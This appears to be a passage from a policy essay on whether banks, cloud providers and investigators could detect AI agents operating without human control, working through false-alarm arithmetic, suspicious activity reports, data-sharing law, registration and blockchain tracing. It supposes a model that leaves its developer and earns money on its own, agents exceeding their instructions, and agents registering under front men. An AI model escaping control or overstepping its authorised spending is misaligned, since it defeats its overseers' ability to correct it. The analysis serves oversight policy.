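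| Sign | Agent in the worked case | Authorised agent | Small software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at all hours | Probably | Probably | Often, if it has staff in several time zones |
| Output beyond one person | No, about 12 coding jobs a month | Often | Yes, if it has several programmers or good coding tools |
| Most income spent on computing | Yes, 58% | Yes, if it does the same work on the same machines | Sometimes, especially if it sells data or hosting |
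| Little household spending | Yes | Usually, if it has a business account | Usually |

Heavy spending on computing looks like the most useful of these, since most small businesses spend more on people than on servers. But someone running an authorised agent for the same clients on the same machines would have the same $3,500 bill.

A lack of household spending is weak evidence that an AI runs a business account, because business accounts seldom show any. An owner usually pays herself a salary or dividend and buys groceries from a personal account. A business account that never paid any owner or employee would be rarer, but it could also belong to someone with a day job who lets the profits of a side business build up.

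More fundamentally, even if the signs reveal that software is doing the work, they can't show whether anyone answers for it. Lawful agents can go a long time without leaving any trace of a human. Under Mao and colleagues' definition, an autonomous financial agent makes payments without a person approving each one, and at the level they call "delegated", people review its work only periodically. Mao and colleagues also describe how ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard for agents, would let programs on the blockchain distinguish an agent's transactions from a human's. That would be better evidence of an agent than odd working hours, but most of the agents it identified would be lawful.

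An authorised agent can also exceed its instructions, as Alibaba's did. If an owner tells her agent to spend $500 on advertising and it spends the money on extra servers, the bank sees an ordinary card payment.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose, in an invented example, that a country has 10 million small business accounts and that 100 of them belong to uncontrolled agents. A test catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. This sounds like an excellent test, but the share of its flags that are right is

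$$\frac{0.9 \times 100}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}900} = \frac{90}{100{,}089}$$

or roughly 1 in 1,100. The test makes about 100,000 mistakes because there are so many lawful accounts to make mistakes about. For half the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one lawful account in 111,000.

The real odds would probably be worse, because a test for signs of AI will make most of its mistakes on businesses that use AI. Suppose 2 million of the accounts lawfully use agents, and the test flags 30% of them and 1% of the other 8 million. It would then produce about 680,000 flags, of which 90 would still be correct. That is roughly 1 in 7,600, and the share would fall as more honest businesses adopted agents.

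If uncontrolled agents ran 10,000 accounts instead of 100, about 1 flag in 77 would be correct. The test's flags are therefore least reliable while uncontrolled agents are rare, which is also when the authorities would have the best chance of containing them.

A 1% error rate isn't obviously pessimistic. In *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025) ran a rule-based screen over 816,227 sales of gaming-related digital collectibles. It produced about 3.06 million alerts, nearly four per sale, partly because it counted buyers and sellers separately and often flagged new wallets. Overall, 4.5% of the sales looked suspicious. A new wallet is about as weak a sign as odd working hours, since every honest newcomer has one.

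The 90% catch rate may also be too high. IBTimes UK's *The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Drive* (2025) reports that investigators found compliance software that couldn't recognise special characters in crypto wallet addresses, so large volumes of transactions skipped the automated checks.

### What happens to the reports banks already file

US institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Reporting all 680,000 flagged accounts in the example would add about 14% to that total.

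Nobody knows how many of the existing reports lead to successful investigations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) that there was no comprehensive government-wide data on the results of those investigations, and recommended that the Justice Department lead an effort to produce it. The department was building a database through its organised crime task forces, but it shut them down in 2025.

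*Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby group, covers institutions that reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the institutions that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. This understates how much investigators use the reports, because they can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. Investigators and other authorised users ran more than 63.9 million searches in 2025. Denmark's follow-up rate was higher, but by a looser measure. Axelsen and colleagues cite over 80,000 Danish reports in 2023, of which fewer than half received any follow-up.

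In 88.6% of the cases that criminal investigators at the US tax authority opened in 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one report that an institution had filed under the Bank Secrecy Act. But only 11.7% of their investigations began with such a report. Investigators therefore seem to use the reports much more often to build a case than to find one, as in the terrorism cases that began with a name. The FBI could link 47.6% of its active organised drug investigations to suspicious activity or cash reports, but only 15.1% of its international terrorism investigations.

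Many suspicious activity reports already describe conduct much like the agent's. In *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, an Adams & Reese lawyer with experience in the field recalls that the reports often concerned "unusual but otherwise lawful" behaviour. According to the IRS, teams in 94 federal judicial districts meet regularly to pick out the reports worth pursuing. They would have to weigh a report about a software company that works at night and rents a lot of servers against reports about fraud and drug money.

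Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the evidence on the whole system. They found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming more difficult or expensive, but they did find evidence that the system helps authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) explains that reports frequently give American investigators more details about traffickers and smugglers, or corroborate the evidence they already have.

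According to Sharman (2025), in *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*, FATF vice-president Jeremy Weil disputed the verdict at a conference in January 2025, calling the system a work in progress. Critics of the paper also objected that nobody knows how much laundering there would be without controls. This is a good objection to calling the system a failure, but it does little to show that the system could find uncontrolled agents. Deterring launderers is different from finding an agent that earns money honestly, and the evidence of the system's success comes from investigations of serious crime.

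AI could reduce the staff time needed to review the flags. Axelsen and colleagues use an estimate of about two hours for an average report, so 680,000 reports would occupy roughly 700 people for a year. Software might do most of that work, but an AI reviewer would see the same genuine invoices as a human reviewer and might just file more reports. Richards, a specialist quoted by Thomson Reuters, expects AI agents at banks to guarantee more reports, but "not necessarily better" ones.

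### Combining bank, platform and cloud records

Someone who could combine records from the freelance site, the bank and the cloud provider might see that no human had been involved in any part of the business for months. Registration could also help by letting banks rule out agents that someone is already responsible for. The table shows the effect of both ideas in the invented example with 2 million lawful users of agents, assuming that the cloud provider's test is as accurate as the bank's, that 95% of lawful users register, and that no uncontrolled agent does.

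| Change | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 680,000 | 1 in 7,600 |
| The cloud provider must also flag the account | 81 | 181,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Banks ignore registered agents | 90 | 110,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Both | 81 | 9,800 | 1 in 120 |

Together, the two changes reduce the workload to what about ten people could review in a year. This large improvement is probably the best argument for trying to detect uncontrolled agents at all.

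But this generously assumes that the bank and the cloud provider make unrelated mistakes. Both would be reacting to software at work, so they would tend to flag the same lawful businesses. If their mistakes among lawful users of agents overlapped completely, the second test alone would still leave 600,000 wrong flags. A cloud record would help most if it showed something that bank records don't, such as whether a person had recently changed the agent's instructions.

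The law also restricts who can combine these records. In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects registered financial institutions from liability when they share information to identify laundering or terrorist activity. In June 2026 FinCEN clarified that this covers suspected fraud, according to Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026). The reason, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Information sharing guidance includes credit union recommendations*, is that fraud offences are among the "specified unlawful activities" behind money laundering. Writing code for a client is not one of those activities, so the clarification doesn't extend the protection to a bank that suspects only that a customer is an AI.

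Institutions may share this information only with others eligible for the programme, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN updates guidance for financial institutions on sharing information about fraud* (2026). An ordinary freelance site or cloud provider isn't a financial institution, so it would be left out. Banks also have reason to be careful because no court has tested the protection and customers can always sue over a wrongful disclosure, as Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent over 30 years at a federal bank regulator, points out in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. The number of suspicious activity reports mentioning section 314(b) rose from 48,223 in 2024 (FinCEN, 2025) to about 65,480 in 2025, but that was still only about 1.4% of the total.

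From 10 July 2027, Article 75 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will give European institutions a broader power to share information with each other and with public authorities (AMLA, 2026). AMLA and the European Data Protection Board are writing joint guidelines on how to share information while protecting personal data. Sharman describes a paper by Wegner, who argues that Article 75 is meant to uphold both sharing and data protection but doesn't resolve the conflict between them. On this view, cautious firms will probably share very little.

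Some of that caution may be unnecessary. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, 2026) summarises discussions among about 170 officials, bankers, technologists and researchers who met in Vilnius in October 2026. Participants thought that institutions hold back intelligence because they often underestimate how much the law lets them share. FATF plans to add information sharing between public and private bodies to its standards. Legislators would still have to decide whether cloud providers should take part, and whether a suspicion that nobody controls an agent is enough to justify sharing a customer's data.

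### A lead from an AI developer

A developer that discovers one of its models is missing could tell investigators when it left, how large it is and what sort of machines can run it. Investigators could then search a much smaller group of accounts.

Suppose the lead narrows the search to 20,000 accounts that started renting suitable machines after the model disappeared, and that copies of the model run 10 of them. The same test would catch 9 of those 10. But almost everyone who rents such machines may be using AI, so the test may still flag many other accounts. If it wrongly flags 30% of them, it will raise about 6,000 false alarms, and only about 1 flag in 670 will be correct. That proportion is over ten times higher than in a search of every account, but the remaining businesses are the hardest to tell from the missing model.

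Investigators wouldn't need a behavioural test if the developer found a more specific lead, such as the address of a server that received the model or a payment account that the agent had used.

Section 314(a) lets investigators quickly search thousands of American institutions for a suspect's accounts, but they might have trouble using it to find an AI acting without permission. According to FinCEN, investigators asked about 6,883 subjects in 2025 and got 64,259 positive responses. The agency says the power covers persons reasonably suspected, on credible evidence, of terrorism or money laundering. A missing model isn't a legal person, and lawful earnings aren't laundering. If a human stole the model and sold access to it, investigators could probably find grounds to search for that person's accounts. If the model left by itself and earned money from freelance coding, they would first need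 to find a company or person acting on its behalf, and then a reason to suspect one of those two crimes.

### What registration would add

Registration could be cheap for honest users, who would give a name once and might then face fewer questions.

The arithmetic above assumes that nearly all lawful agents register. If only half did, a million would remain unregistered, and the bank's test would wrongly flag 300,000 of them, plus 80,000 businesses that don't use agents. The odds that a flag had caught an AI acting without permission would be about 1 in 4,200. Early voluntary registers are unlikely to do much better than that.

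An uncontrolled agent could also appear on the register under a front man's name. If half of the 100 agents did, the bank would ignore them along with the lawful ones, and the test would catch about 45 instead of 90. The registrar could reduce this problem by occasionally checking whether the people on the register knew what their agents were doing.

### Reconstructing control from a blockchain

TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis tools, is more optimistic. Its *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* claims that investigators can combine blockchain data with behavioural analysis to "reconstruct intent, control pathways, and economic beneficiaries", even when software made the payments. If this worked reliably for self-held wallets, it would fill one of the largest gaps in the agent's financial records.

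The company describes the method more modestly. Blockchain analysis can group wallets that seem to belong together and trace money to where someone cashes it out. To establish who set the agent up, investigators may also need server logs, cloud records and other evidence from outside the blockchain. In the worked case, those records are hard to obtain without already knowing which company to ask about.

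TRM Labs also assumes that there is a human behind the agent, and treats the main task as tracing the agent's authority back to the people who designed it, deployed it or profited from it. This is sensible for fraud, where somebody usually wants the money. In the worked case, the trail might lead from the agent's clients to its wallet and then to a cloud computing bill. An investigator who found no human at the end couldn't easily tell whether there was none or the search had missed one.

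The article gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how often the method works. A fair test would give analysts a mix of wallets controlled by people, by authorised agents and by agents that their owners had deliberately left to run alone. The analysts would sort the wallets without being told who controlled each one, and the testers, who would know, would publish both the hits and the false alarms. Even a good result would need the same arithmetic as the bank's test, because lawful wallets would vastly outnumber the others.

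Blockchain tracing firms have worked for years on linking wallets to people, yet participants at the Vilnius summit concluded that no institution is responsible for the problem of identifying who controls a wallet. They proposed a new centre to develop a common method. This suggests that investigators can't yet routinely look up who controls a wallet, though it doesn't show that TRM Labs is wrong about any particular case.

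### The cost to lawful customers

A wrong flag can be harmless if an employee reviews the file for a few minutes and closes it. It can also lead to delayed payments, repeated requests for documents or a closed account. A small firm that can't pay its cloud provider may quickly lose its website and its clients. If the bank has filed a suspicious activity report, it can't tell the customer, who may not know what to correct.

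In the invented example, if banks closed 5% of the 680,000 flagged accounts, about 34,000 businesses would lose their accounts. Even if the closures included all 90 of the agents caught, more than 370 lawful businesses would lose an account for every agent that did. Some honest people would be much more likely to be affected than others because they fit the signs better. For example, a programmer in Nairobi with clients in California may work through the night, keep her household money elsewhere and use an agent to compete with larger firms.

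Banks might also turn away every business that uses AI agents instead of checking each one. Sharman describes how regulators told banks to weigh each customer's risk before dropping them, but also threatened to fine banks that kept customers who were too risky. Banks tended to cut off entire classes of customers, such as firms that send money abroad for migrants. A bank that faced penalties for serving an uncontrolled agent, and had no good way to recognise one, would have a similar reason to refuse them all.

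A bank could avoid much of this harm by asking who is responsible for the agent before restricting the account, since most owners could answer the same day.
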